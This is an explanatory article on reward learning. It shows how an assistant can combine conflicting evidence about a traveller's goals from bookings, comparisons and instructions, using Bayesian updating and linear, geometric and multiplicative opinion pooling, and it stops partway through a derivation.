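# How to pool conflicting evidence about intended goals from demonstrations, rankings and instructions

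## What demonstrations, rankings and instructions say about a goal

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers a person's goal from evidence about that person. It exists because people find it hard to write a goal down in full. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may pick an itinerary with a very long layover, which the traveller would hate but never thought to forbid. The agent could have learned about the traveller's dislike of long layovers from past bookings, or by asking which of two itineraries the traveller prefers.

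The three main sources of evidence about a person's goal are demonstrations (what the person does), rankings (how the person orders outcomes, most often two at a time) and instructions (what the person says). These sources often disagree. A system that uses more than one can end up with several beliefs about the same goal, but it needs a single belief to act on. Statisticians and philosophers have long studied the same problem for panels of human experts, under the name probabilistic opinion pooling.

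### Goals, priors and posteriors

The usual formal description of a goal is a reward function, a rule that gives higher scores to outcomes or behaviour the person wants more. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight by its departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and a traveller by a weight between −1 and 1 for each feature. A flight's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. A traveller with a weight of −1 on price and 0 on everything else cares only about a low fare.

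An assistant cannot see the weights. What it can hold is a probability for each candidate reward function. The probabilities before the evidence comes in are the prior, and the probabilities afterwards are the posterior. Between them stands the likelihood, the probability of the observed evidence if a given goal were the true one. Bayes' rule connects the three:

P(r | e) = P(e | r) · P(r) / Σ P(e | r′) · P(r′)

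Here r is a reward function and e is the evidence. The sum runs over every candidate r′ and makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. The likelihood P(e | r) is easy to mistake for the posterior P(r | e). A booking can be very probable for someone who prefers low fares but still be weak evidence of that preference if most other travellers would have made it too. When more evidence arrives, the old posterior becomes the new prior, as van Steenkiste and Linzen explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026).

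*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that follows this rule exactly. It starts by giving equal probability to each of 624 possible simulated travellers, then updates those probabilities each round based on which of three flights the traveller picks. On new sets of three flights, it predicted the traveller's choice correctly 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with a third for random guessing.

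The simulated travellers always take the flight that scores highest, but real people book in a hurry and misread timetables. If the assistant assumed that people always choose the best flight, one mistaken booking would reduce the probability of the true goal to zero, and no later evidence could raise it again. So the likelihood has to give mistakes a nonzero probability.

### How a choice becomes a likelihood

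*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every piece of evidence as a choice the person made, and specifies two things about it. The choice set C contains the options the person was choosing from, whether or not anyone listed them, and the grounding function ψ translates each option into behaviour. Grounding is necessary because reward functions score behaviour and can't directly score a sentence or the press of a button. When somebody switches a robot off, for instance, the options are pressing the button and doing nothing. Pressing it grounds to the path the robot had covered so far, followed by standing still. Doing nothing grounds to the rest of the path the robot was going to take. The press can then be treated as a comparison between two paths, which a reward function can score.

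With those two pieces in place, the probability that the person picks option c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all options c′ in C. If an option grounds to several possible behaviours, the expected reward takes the place of r(ψ(c)). A person who chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational: the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Take two options one point of reward apart. At β = 0 the person picks the better one half the time, at β = 1 about 73% of the time and at β = 2.2 about 90%, and as β grows without limit the mistakes vanish. How to find the right β for each source is a problem of its own.

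Psychologists and economists used the Boltzmann formula long before reward learning researchers did, and Jeon and colleagues add a derivation to justify it. Suppose a person does not always choose the best option but on average gets within a fixed margin of it. Of all the ways such a person might choose, the Boltzmann formula has maximum entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond the margin itself. A wider margin gives a lower β. The derivation covers people who are sloppy, but not people whose mistakes all lean one way. For them the model may be misspecified, meaning that no value of β can describe how the evidence arose.

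The choice set is often a guess too. Suppose an assistant assumes that Alice picked a night flight from everything on sale that day, when her employer's booking site showed her only night flights. The assistant will infer that she prefers night flights, although her booking is no evidence of that.

### Three likelihoods, worked through on Alice's flights

An assistant books flights for a traveller called Alice, but doesn't know whether she wants low fares (F) or whether she wants to avoid night flights (N). F and N are independent and each has a prior probability of 0.5, so each of the four possible goals starts at 0.25. A flight earns one point for a low fare if F is true, and one point for leaving by day if N is true. If F is false, Alice doesn't care about the fare, and if N is false, she doesn't care about the hour. The four available flights are cheap by night, cheap by day, expensive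 by night and expensive by day. We set β to 2.2, so that a gap of one point gives odds of nine to one in favour of the higher-scoring flight.

A demonstration is a choice from everything the person could have done. The literature calls a complete course of behaviour a trajectory, written ξ, and the set of all of them Ξ. The grounding leaves each trajectory as it is, and the likelihood is

P(ξ | r) = exp(β · r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β · r(ξ′)), summed over all ξ′ in Ξ

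Suppose Alice books the cheap night flight. The probability of that booking is 0.45 if she wants low fares and does not mind nights, 0.25 if she cares about neither, 0.09 if she cares about both, and 0.05 if she only wants to avoid nights. By Bayes' rule, this one booking changes both the probability that she wants low fares, to P(F) = 0.64, and the probability that she wants to avoid nights, to P(N) = 0.17.

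For behaviour that unfolds over many steps, such as driving or walking through a building, many researchers apply the formula to each action separately. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz et al., 2026) multiplies the probabilities of all the actions in a demonstration. It replaces the reward with the action's Q-value, which is the total reward the person can expect from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. Alice's flight booking has a single step, so the two versions agree.

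In a pairwise comparison the choice set shrinks to the two trajectories on show:

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂ | r) = exp(β · r(ξ₁)) / [exp(β · r(ξ₁)) + exp(β · r(ξ₂))]

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. A longer ranking can be treated as a series of choices, first the best of all the options, then the best of those that remain. If the assistant shows Alice the two day flights and she prefers the cheap one, that answer has probability 0.9 under F and 0.5 otherwise, so P(F) rises to 0.64 while P(N) stays at 0.5. Four such answers would raise P(F) to 0.91 if they were independent given her goal.

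A comparison gives information about how two options differ, while a demonstration gives information about all the available options at once. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference by how much of the space of reward functions remains consistent with the evidence. With five pieces of evidence of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest region. With unlimited evidence, the order reversed and comparisons left the smallest, because a teacher can compare any two trajectories, while a demonstration only shows which trajectory is best. The analysis assumes that people are perfectly reliable, but how much a noisy human teaches also depends on β.

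Instructions need a real grounding. Let λ be a sentence, Λ the set of sentences the person might have used, and G(λ) the set of trajectories that comply with λ. Jeon and colleagues ground a sentence to a random pick from the trajectories that comply with it:

P(λ | r) = exp(β · average of r over G(λ)) / Σ exp(β · average of r over G(λ′)), summed over all λ′ in Λ

Suppose Alice can say "avoid night flights", "find a low fare" or "any flight will do", and she says the first. The probability that she would say this is 0.6 if she only minds nights, 0.43 if she minds both nights and fares, 0.33 if she minds neither, and 0.2 if she only minds fares. P(N), the probability that she minds nights, rises to 0.66. P(F), the probability that she minds fares, drops to 0.40 because she could have asked for a low fare and didn't, and under the formula that omission is evidence. Linguists call this pragmatic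 reasoning. Jeon and colleagues illustrate it with a robot told to stay out of the water. The robot could comply by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stand still.

Other researchers give the speaker more to aim at. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, studied people booking flights through a partner, and assumed that a sentence does two jobs: it gets the right flight booked now, and it tells the listener something about the speaker's tastes for later. Their likelihood is a weighted mixture,

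P(u | r) = α · P_action(u | r) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | r)

where u is the utterance and α is the speaker's concern with the booking at hand. A customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight", when that flight also happens to be the expensive one, has revealed more about airlines than about money. A method that looks only at the flight booked would miss this. Across new sets of flights, the full model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treat language purely as a description of actions.

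*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instructions, which name an action ("take that one"), from descriptions, which give information about the reward itself ("green ones are tasty"). Both are instructions in the broad sense, since in both the evidence is what the person says. In the paper's model, a helpful speaker names actions to a listener under close supervision and gives descriptions to one who will soon be choosing alone. The same words can therefore support different conclusions, depending on how much freedom the speaker expected the listener to have.

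### When Alice's bookings and her words disagree

Suppose that, with more evidence, Alice's past bookings alone give P(F) = 0.9 and P(N) = 0.2, while her instructions alone give P(F) = 0.2 and P(N) = 0.9. For simplicity, this example assumes that F and N are independent within each source. If the only flights on sale had been a cheap one at night and an expensive one during the day, each booking would have made F and N dependent.

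The bookings give a probability of 0.72 that Alice wants low fares and doesn't mind night flights. The instructions give that goal a probability of only 0.02, and give 0.72 to the opposite goal of avoiding night flights whatever the fare. Each source gives a probability of 0.18 that she wants both low fares and no night flights.

The example adapts one from *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021). In the paper, Alice asks for the shortest flight, though she has usually booked cheaper ones. The flights on sale cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours respectively. The request yields a reward function that subtracts 1 point per dollar and 9 points per hour. The bookings yield one that subtracts 9 points per dollar and 1 point per hour.

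An assistant can combine the sources at four stages, and the choice of stage matters as much as the rule for combining them. It can combine the raw evidence, putting the bookings and the sentences through one calculation that assigns each a likelihood and produces a single posterior. Baur and colleagues take this approach. They contrast it with training a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and then merging the models, which leaves open how to reconcile scores on different scales.

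The system can instead compute a posterior over goals from each source and then combine the posteriors through opinion pooling. This step requires only the two sets of probabilities, not the bookings and sentences behind them.

It could also keep only the best-guess reward function from each source and combine them. In the dollars-and-hours example, averaging the two gives a reward function that subtracts 5 points for each dollar and each hour. The $2 flight then scores highest, even though the $9 flight scores highest under the reward function from the request and the $1 flight under the one from the bookings.

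The last option is to combine behaviour, for instance by taking the $1 flight on half of the trips and the $9 flight on the rest. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a subtler version that simulates a mixture of the behaviour the two reward functions produce, then infers which reward functions would explain that mixture. This again produces a belief about the reward function.

Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that many different beliefs lead to the same way of choosing, and many ways of choosing lead to the same action, so an action alone does not identify the beliefs behind it. Two sources may recommend the same flight today for different reasons and disagree tomorrow, when the timetable changes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that correct behaviour is enough if the system will only act in the setting where it learned, but that for a new setting the candidate reward functions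 must include the true one.

### Pooling rules and axioms

A pooling rule combines several probability distributions over the same possibilities into one. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, set out three main families of these rules. Here, P₁(g) and P₂(g) are the probabilities that two sources give to a goal g, p(g) is their shared prior, w₁ and w₂ are non-negative weights that sum to one, and k is whatever constant makes the results sum to one.

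Linear pooling: P(g) = w₁ · P₁(g) + w₂ · P₂(g)

Geometric pooling: P(g) = k · P₁(g)^w₁ · P₂(g)^w₂

Multiplicative pooling: P(g) = k · P₁(g) · P₂(g) / p(g)

The division by p(g) is there because both posteriors already contain the prior, and a plain product would count it twice. With n sources the divisor is p(g) to the power n − 1. Putting all the weight on one source, in either of the first two formulas, gives the expert rule, which adopts that source's distribution and ignores the other. For Alice, with equal weights and figures rounded to two places, the rules give:

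| Goal | Bookings | Instructions | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low fares and no night flights | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Low fares, nights are fine | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| No night flights, any fare | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Neither matters | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| P(F) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

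All three rules make F more likely than not, so an assistant that only needed a yes or no about low fares would act the same under each. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) warn about this effect in *Every pooling rule has its world*. The three rules turn reports of 0.3 and 0.8 into 0.55, 0.57 and 0.63, and a test that only checks whether the answer is above one half cannot distinguish them. The full table shows that linear pooling ranks the two conflicting goals highest, while the other two rules favour the goal on which Alice wants both things.

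Theorists mostly choose among pooling rules by the axiomatic method. They write down general requirements, called axioms, and check which rules meet them. One simple axiom is unanimity preservation, which requires that if all the sources hold the same distribution, the pool must hold it too. Linear and geometric pooling meet this requirement, but multiplicative pooling does not. If two sources both put F at 0.9 and the prior was 0.5, multiplicative pooling returns 0.99. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the two sources drew on the same information, so the axiom itself needs a defence. Dietrich and List note that a list of axioms may be met by one family of rules, by several, or by none. The method is appealing because people can argue about one requirement at a time. But Tammet and colleagues object that axioms describe a rule's formal properties and do not settle which rule is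 correct given how a particular set of reports came about.

With people, the hard part is working out how their reports came about. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give another example, in which Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have praised the toast to impress her friends, or she may sincerely want to eat better and give in when the cake is in front of her. The evidence is the same either way, but her choices are the better guide to her goal in the first case and her words are in the second.

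Experiments have not shown that one source of evidence is best in general either. Ellis and Huang had 267 people choose between lotteries and then write a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. An agent that saw only the past choices predicted 74% of their later choices, compared with 71% for an agent that saw only the prompt. Choices gave better predictions for about half of the people, prompts for about a quarter, and the two did equally well for the rest. When the choices and the prompt implied different lotteries, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed the prompt more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did.

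Those models resolved the conflict one way or the other, though nobody had specified a rule for doing so. The explicit proposals are to multiply the evidence, average the beliefs, keep the disagreement open, or let one source override the others. They differ on what the assistant should believe about Alice's goal when her bookings and her instructions conflict.

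## First view: multiply the evidence within one model of the person

The first proposal treats Alice's bookings and her instructions as two observations of the same thing, her goal. Probability theory already fixes how to combine two observations, so on this view there is no pooling rule left to choose. Write e₁ for the bookings and e₂ for the instructions. Bayes' rule needs the likelihood of both together, and if the two are independent given the goal, that likelihood splits into two factors:

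P(r | e₁, e₂) ∝ P(e₁ | r) · P(e₂ | r) · P(r)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one.

Independence given the goal means that someone who already knew Alice's goal could not predict her words any better after seeing her bookings. Her bookings and words are still related, because the same preferences influence both. An employer's travel policy that influenced both would violate this condition, and sources that share an error then need less weight than multiplying the evidence gives them.

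Jeon and colleagues use the same product for any number of choices of any kind, with a separate rationality coefficient β for each that acts as a weight. If β is 0 for some source, its evidence is equally probable under every goal and its factor cancels out. If β is high, the likelihoods differ sharply between goals and the source shifts the posterior a lot. The model can also include a further factor for the person's choice of which kind of evidence to give. For example, somebody who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct its movement or speak to it.

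### Pooling when only the posteriors are available

The assistant may receive only posteriors instead of the raw evidence, for example if one program processed the bookings and another the messages. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) shows that the assistant can still recover the product, provided it knows the prior that the programs shared.

Each source's posterior is its likelihood times the prior p(r), rescaled. Dividing the posterior by the prior therefore gives back the likelihood, up to a constant:

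P(eₖ | r) ∝ Pₖ(r) / p(r)

Putting these recovered likelihoods into Bayes' rule for K sources gives

P(r | e₁, …, e_K) ∝ p(r) · [P₁(r) / p(r)] · … · [P_K(r) / p(r)] = P₁(r) · … · P_K(r) / p(r)^(K−1)

This is multiplicative pooling. Koliander and colleagues call the left-hand side the oracle posterior, because it is what someone with all the raw evidence would believe. If the independence condition holds, the pool matches it exactly, so the assistant loses no information by not seeing the bookings or the messages. Dietrich and List derive the same family of rules from an axiom called individualwise Bayesianity.

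For Alice, this rule gave a probability of 0.48 to wanting both low fares and no night flights. The reason is easier to see in odds. The bookings give odds of 9 to 1 that Alice wants low fares, and the instructions give odds of 4 to 1 against. Multiplying 9/1 by 1/4 gives 9 to 4, or a probability of 0.69. The probability that she wants no night flights is also 0.69, because there the instructions give odds of 9 to 1 in favor and the bookings give 4 to 1 against. Both F and N started at 0.5, so the combined evidence raised both. The bookings outweigh the instructions on fares, and the instructions outweigh the bookings on night flights, so the most probable goal is that Alice wants a cheap flight by day.

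### Why agreement should strengthen a belief

Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who each give a probability of 0.9 that greenhouse gas concentrations exceed a critical threshold. If each expert started from a much lower prior and reached 0.9 on evidence that the others have not seen, the panel has more evidence than any one member, so its probability should be above 0.9. If all the experts had instead put the probability at 0.1 on separate evidence, the panel's should be below 0.1. Averaging would give 0.9 or 0.1 however many experts joined.

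The correct pooled probability depends on the prior. If the prior was 0.5, two reports of 0.9 pool to 0.99, because each report contains evidence of 9 to 1. If the prior was 0.1, each expert must have found evidence of 81 to 1 to reach 0.9, and the pool rises to 0.999. If the prior was 0.9, the reports contain no net evidence, and the pool stays at 0.9. A plain product that doesn't divide by the prior would give 0.99 in all three cases.

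Few people object to multiplying evidence from a single source. If Alice picks the cheaper of two day flights four times, they would let the fourth choice add to the evidence from the first three. A defender of the first view can ask why the rule should change when the fifth piece of evidence is a sentence she writes or says.

### Treating the reports as data

The derivation above assumes that each report is a correctly calculated posterior. Supra-Bayesian pooling, which Dietrich and List trace to work by Morris in 1974, drops that assumption. It imagines an observer who treats the sources' reports as data, like readings from an instrument, and asks how probable those reports would be under each possible goal. If the reports are q₁ to q_K, the observer's posterior is

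P(r | q₁, …, q_K) ∝ P(q₁, …, q_K | r) · P(r)

Suppose the program that reads Alice's messages reports P(F) = 0.2, which at face value is evidence of 4 to 1 against low fares. Suppose also that the assistant has records of earlier travellers, and the program gave this same report for 60% of those who wanted low fares and 80% of those who did not. The report is then evidence of only 4 to 3 against. Combined with the 9 to 1 from the bookings, it gives odds of 27 to 4 for low fares, so P(F) is 0.87 instead of 0.69.

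Koliander and colleagues prove that the supra-Bayesian answer is the same as multiplicative pooling if the reports are correct posteriors from independent evidence. The approach can also handle dependent sources, as long as the observer knows how they depend on each other. Even then, the answer may fall short of the oracle posterior, because the reports do not always preserve everything that matters when the raw evidence is considered together.

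For this approach, the observer needs a model that gives the probability of every possible set of reports under every possible goal. Much of the early literature made this manageable by assuming that the errors in the sources' average estimates followed a joint Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Dietrich and List call supra-Bayesian pooling a very natural approach for a committed Bayesian, perhaps even the rationally required one, but doubt that anyone could say where such a rich model would come from in practice.

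### Instructions as cooperative speech

Language is hard to fit into a product of likelihoods because what a sentence means often depends on what the speaker is doing. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) address this by modeling words and actions as having a common cause. Their system, CLIPS, assumes that a person with a goal first makes a joint plan for what they and the assistant will do. The person then carries out their own part, choosing actions by the Boltzmann formula, and sometimes speaks. To speak, the person selects a few important upcoming actions from the plan and puts them into words. A large language model supplies the probability of the actual wording given the selected actions.

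The posterior over goals g and plans π then multiplies a factor for words and a factor for actions at every time step t:

P(g, π | words, actions) ∝ P(g, π) · ∏ P(uₜ | sₜ, π) · P(aₜ | sₜ, π)

Here sₜ is the situation, aₜ is the person's action and uₜ is what the person says, which may be nothing. Both factors depend on the same plan and situation, so if someone asks for help with "that door" while walking towards one door and away from another, the model can infer which door they mean. The product excludes the assistant's own actions. If they counted as evidence, an assistant that had stood still so far might infer that the person's goal needed no help.

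Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 grid-world puzzles and 25 problems in a simulated household. In the grid world, a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key when there are three, and the assistant must work out which one leads to the gem the person wants. They compared the full system with versions that used only the words or only the actions. Path length is the number of steps needed to reach the goal with the assistant's help, relative to the number needed with the full system.

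| Evidence used | Probability given to the true goal, puzzles | Probability given to the true goal, household | Path length, puzzles | Path length, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 |

A blind guess among four gems would score 0.25, so the actions helped little by themselves. But adding them to the words raised the score from 0.55 to 0.74. The researchers also showed the puzzles to 100 people, who gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67. The system's probabilities for the goals had a correlation of 0.93 with theirs, compared with 0.74 for words alone and 0.15 for actions alone.

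These results are good evidence for joint modelling when each source is incomplete, but much weaker evidence for multiplying sources that contradict each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the problems to vary how much the words and actions reveal, and the assistant worked with a simulated person who planned cooperatively, just as the model assumes. A cooperative planner's words and actions would rarely conflict the way Alice's words and bookings do. The system also checks every possible goal and plan one by one, which the researchers acknowledge becomes unworkable when there are many more of them.

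### Preference training as multiplication

Developers of large language models also multiply demonstrations by rankings, although the usual recipe doesn't look like pooling. A model first learns to imitate text that people have written, which is a very large set of demonstrations. The result is a policy π₀ that gives every possible output x a probability. People then compare pairs of outputs, and a second model learns a reward function r(x) from their rankings. Finally, the developers train the policy π to maximise

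J(π) = (average of r(x) under π) − τ · KL(π, π₀)

The last term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. KL(π, π₀) is the average of log[π(x) / π₀(x)] under π. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. τ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π₀. Without this penalty, the best policy would always produce the single output with the highest reward.

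Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what the penalty does. Define a new policy

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x) / τ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives r(x) = τ · log[π\*(x) / π₀(x)] + τ · log Z. Substituting that into J(π), the π₀ terms cancel and leave

J(π) = τ · log Z − τ · KL(π, π\*)

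The first term is the same for every policy. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*. So the best policy is the one learned from demonstrations, multiplied by an exponential of the reward learned from rankings. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof for agents that act over many steps.

The exponential is the Boltzmann formula again, with 1/τ in place of β. Suppose a model trained on travel agents' emails recommends the night flight 80% of the time and the day flight 20%, and the reward function gives the day flight one point more. With 1/τ = 2.2, the odds of recommending the day flight rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 0.69. The same arithmetic gave 0.69 for Alice's low fares.

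Korbak and colleagues interpret π₀ as the prior, the exponential as the likelihood and π\* as the posterior. The algebra is exact, but the hypotheses are outputs, not goals. The "evidence" is that an output is optimal, which nobody observes. They assign this a probability of exp(r(x)) after shifting all the rewards to zero or below. The difference between outputs and goals matters when the system acts. An assistant that believes with probability 0.69 that Alice prefers day flights would always book her one if the stakes were equal, or it might ask her. A model trained this way recommends a day flight 69% of the time and a night flight 31%, and the formula contains no belief about what Alice wants.

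The Bayesian reading has practical limits too. It describes the best possible policy, which training only approximates. As Korbak and colleagues concede, it also doesn't specify how to set τ, which determines how much weight the rankings get relative to the demonstrations. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty often differs little in practice from stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance from π₀. The single reward function also hides disagreement between annotators. In two projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, pairs of annotators agreed on only 68% and 72% of comparisons.

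### Two confident sources that conflict

The main objection to multiplying concerns sources that are both confident and far apart. Suppose the unknown is a single number w, the weight that Alice's reward function gives to flying at night. Her words lead to a Gaussian belief with mean −5 and variance 1, a strong dislike. Her bookings lead to one with mean +5 and variance 1, a strong liking. If the prior is flat, multiplicative pooling gives

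exp(−(w + 5)² / 2) · exp(−(w − 5)² / 2) = exp(−w² − 25)

After rescaling, this is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/2. It is narrower than the distribution from either source, with 95% of its probability between −1.4 and 1.4. Each source alone put less than 0.02% of its probability in that range. The assistant would be nearly certain that Alice hardly cares whether she flies at night, even though her words and her bookings are both strong evidence against that conclusion.

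This problem arises whenever the beliefs are Gaussian. In the formula that Koliander and colleagues derive for independent sources, the pooled variance depends on the variances of the prior and of the sources' observations, but not on how far apart the sources' means are. It would be the same if the two means were −50 and +50. The effect was harmless in the earlier flight example because both sources gave a reasonably high probability, 0.18, to the goal that ranked first after pooling.

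Krasheninnikov and colleagues take this kind of conflict as a sign that at least one of the likelihoods comes from a misspecified model. They accept that multiplying the likelihoods is right when the models are right, but think an agent should adopt a broader belief when the likelihoods conflict. Jeon and colleagues, who recommend multiplying, also warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

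### The reply: a better model of the person

Defenders of multiplication answer that the product followed correctly from the model, and that the model was absurd. If both sources had an error variance of 1, the gap between their means would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, and a gap of 10 would occur less than once in a hundred billion cases. An assistant that sees such a gap should conclude that the model is wrong and replace it with one that allows for the ways words and actions can fail to reflect a goal.

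The false peak at zero disappears if the model allows, even crudely, for unreliable sources. Suppose that each source has a 5% chance of being worthless, in which case its mean could have fallen anywhere between −20 and 20 whatever Alice wanted, and that w could also be anywhere in that range. Multiplying the new likelihoods puts about 49% of the probability around −5, 49% around +5, and the small remainder across the whole range. If the two means had been −0.5 and +0.5, the same model would have given a 99% probability that both sources were sound, and would have kept the narrow peak between them. The revised model still only multiplies likelihoods, but it concentrates the probability when the sources agree and keeps both answers probable when they conflict. Even a one-in-a-million chance of failure would be enough to remove the false peak.

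The share of each remaining peak is much more sensitive. If Alice's words had a 10% chance of being worthless and her bookings a 1% chance, the odds would be 11 to 1 that she likes night flights. Swapping those two figures would reverse the odds. The assistant can't work out which figures are right from one set of bookings and one set of messages.

There are other ways to repair the model. Perhaps Alice books night flights for work and was talking about holidays when she complained about them. Then she has one weight for work and another for holidays, and her words and bookings do not conflict. Or perhaps she sincerely wants to stop flying at night but keeps giving in to a convenient timetable. Each of these models explains the same evidence but calls for a different booking. We can use Bayes' rule to compare them, but only if we have included them and given each a prior probability.

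## Second view: average the beliefs that the sources support

Multiplying evidence requires a model of how Alice's bookings and her words can each mislead. Averaging needs less: one posterior and one weight for each source. On the question of whether Alice wants low fares, the bookings give 0.9 and the instructions give 0.2. With equal weights, linear pooling gives

(0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55

and geometric pooling gives

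√(0.9 · 0.2) / [√(0.9 · 0.2) + √(0.1 · 0.8)] = 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.60

On night flights the two sources swap numbers, so the answers are again 0.55 and 0.60. Multiplying gave 0.69 on both questions. The two averages give similar answers here, but they suit different situations and fail in different ways.

### Linear pooling when exactly one source is right

In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) discuss a case from the philosopher David Christensen in which five friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly. One of them works out that each share is $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen holds that both should now give the two answers equal credence. This averages their beliefs rather than their answers, so $43 and $45 each get about half of the probability, while $44, which neither calculation supports, gets almost none.

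Linear pooling is correct for cases like this, where exactly one source is right and the other carries no information. Suppose that either Alice's bookings show what she wants and she wrote her messages to please a colleague, or her messages are sincere and her employer chose the flights. Whichever story is true, the assistant should adopt the posterior from the good source. Since it doesn't know which story is true, the rules of probability give

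P(g) = P(bookings are right) · P₁(g) + P(instructions are right) · P₂(g)

This is linear pooling, where each weight is the probability that the source's model is right. Koliander and colleagues point out that statisticians use the same formula to average over rival models.

On this reading, linear pooling is Bayes' rule applied to a particular model of Alice. It gives the wrong answer if both sources are informative, because it ignores what each adds to the other. If both might be worthless, the assistant can add another distribution, such as the prior, with its own weight. The weights should also change as evidence arrives. If Alice makes ten bookings that were very unlikely under the bookings model, the probability that this model is right should fall, but fixed weights would leave it unchanged.

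### Two axioms that single out linear pooling

A second argument for linear pooling requires no assumption about which source is right. Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981 proved that, if there are more than two possibilities, linear pooling is the only rule that satisfies the axioms of unanimity preservation and eventwise independence. Eventwise independence requires that the pooled probability of an event depend only on the probabilities the sources give to that event. To pool the probability that Alice wants low fares, the assistant may use the sources' probabilities for that, 0.9 and 0.2, but nothing about night flights.

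The reason is that probabilities have to add up. Let D be the function that turns the sources' probabilities for an event into the pooled one. Take three goals A, B and C, and let the two sources give x₁ and x₂ to A, and y₁ and y₂ to B. The pooled probability of "A or B" must equal the pooled probability of A plus that of B:

D(x₁ + y₁, x₂ + y₂) = D(x₁, x₂) + D(y₁, y₂)

The only functions that satisfy this everywhere and stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Unanimity forces the weights to sum to one. Setting y₁ and y₂ to zero shows that D must be the same for every event, although the axiom alone would allow it to differ.

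With only two possibilities, the pooled probabilities of A and not-A only have to sum to one, and many rules satisfy this, including geometric pooling. With three possibilities, geometric pooling can change the probability of A even when the sources agree on it. Suppose both sources give A a probability of 0.5, but one gives B 0.4 and C 0.1, while the other gives B 0.1 and C 0.4. Linear pooling leaves A at 0.5, but geometric pooling raises it to 0.56 because the disagreement about B and C shrinks their values before rescaling.

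The theorem also rules out trusting the bookings more on fares and the words more on night flights, which an assistant might reasonably want to do. Suppose the better source gets a weight of 0.8 on each question. Then P(F) and P(N) both come to 0.76. Both sources give 0.18 to the goal of having low fares and no night flights, so its pooled probability is 0.18 whatever the weights. This leaves 0.58 for wanting only low fares and 0.58 for wanting only to avoid night flights, so the probabilities of the three goals sum to 1.34. Dietrich and List note that weights that vary by event can break additivity in this way.

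Dietrich and List offer two practical defences of eventwise independence. People can pool one question at a time, and nobody can change the answer to one question by adding others. If a developer later adds seat preferences to Alice's possible goals, the pooled probability that she wants low fares won't change, as long as the sources' own probabilities for it stay the same. However, the axiom also covers artificial events, and Dietrich and List see no reason why the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should be calculated without using the sources' probabilities for snow and for wind. The axiom also conflicts with independence preservation.

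They conclude that linear pooling can be justified procedurally, as a fair way to represent several people's opinions, but not epistemically. The mixture reading above does give it a narrow epistemic justification. Fairness gives little reason to use linear pooling in Alice's case, since the assistant wrongs nobody by ignoring her old bookings. It matters more when the sources are different people.

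### Geometric pooling when the sources share information

Suppose two programs read the same message, in which Alice complains about a night flight. Both start from a prior of 0.5. One treats the message as 9 to 1 evidence that she wants to avoid such flights and reports 0.9. The other treats it as 4 to 1 evidence and reports 0.8. Multiplying the odds would give 36 to 1, or 0.97, but that would count the same message twice. Geometric pooling takes the square root of 36 and gives 6 to 1, or 0.86.

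The general argument takes one line. Let the sources start from different priors p₁ and p₂ and update on the same evidence with likelihood L. Each posterior is then proportional to its prior times L, and

P₁^w₁ · P₂^w₂ ∝ p₁^w₁ · p₂^w₂ · L^(w₁ + w₂) = p₁^w₁ · p₂^w₂ · L

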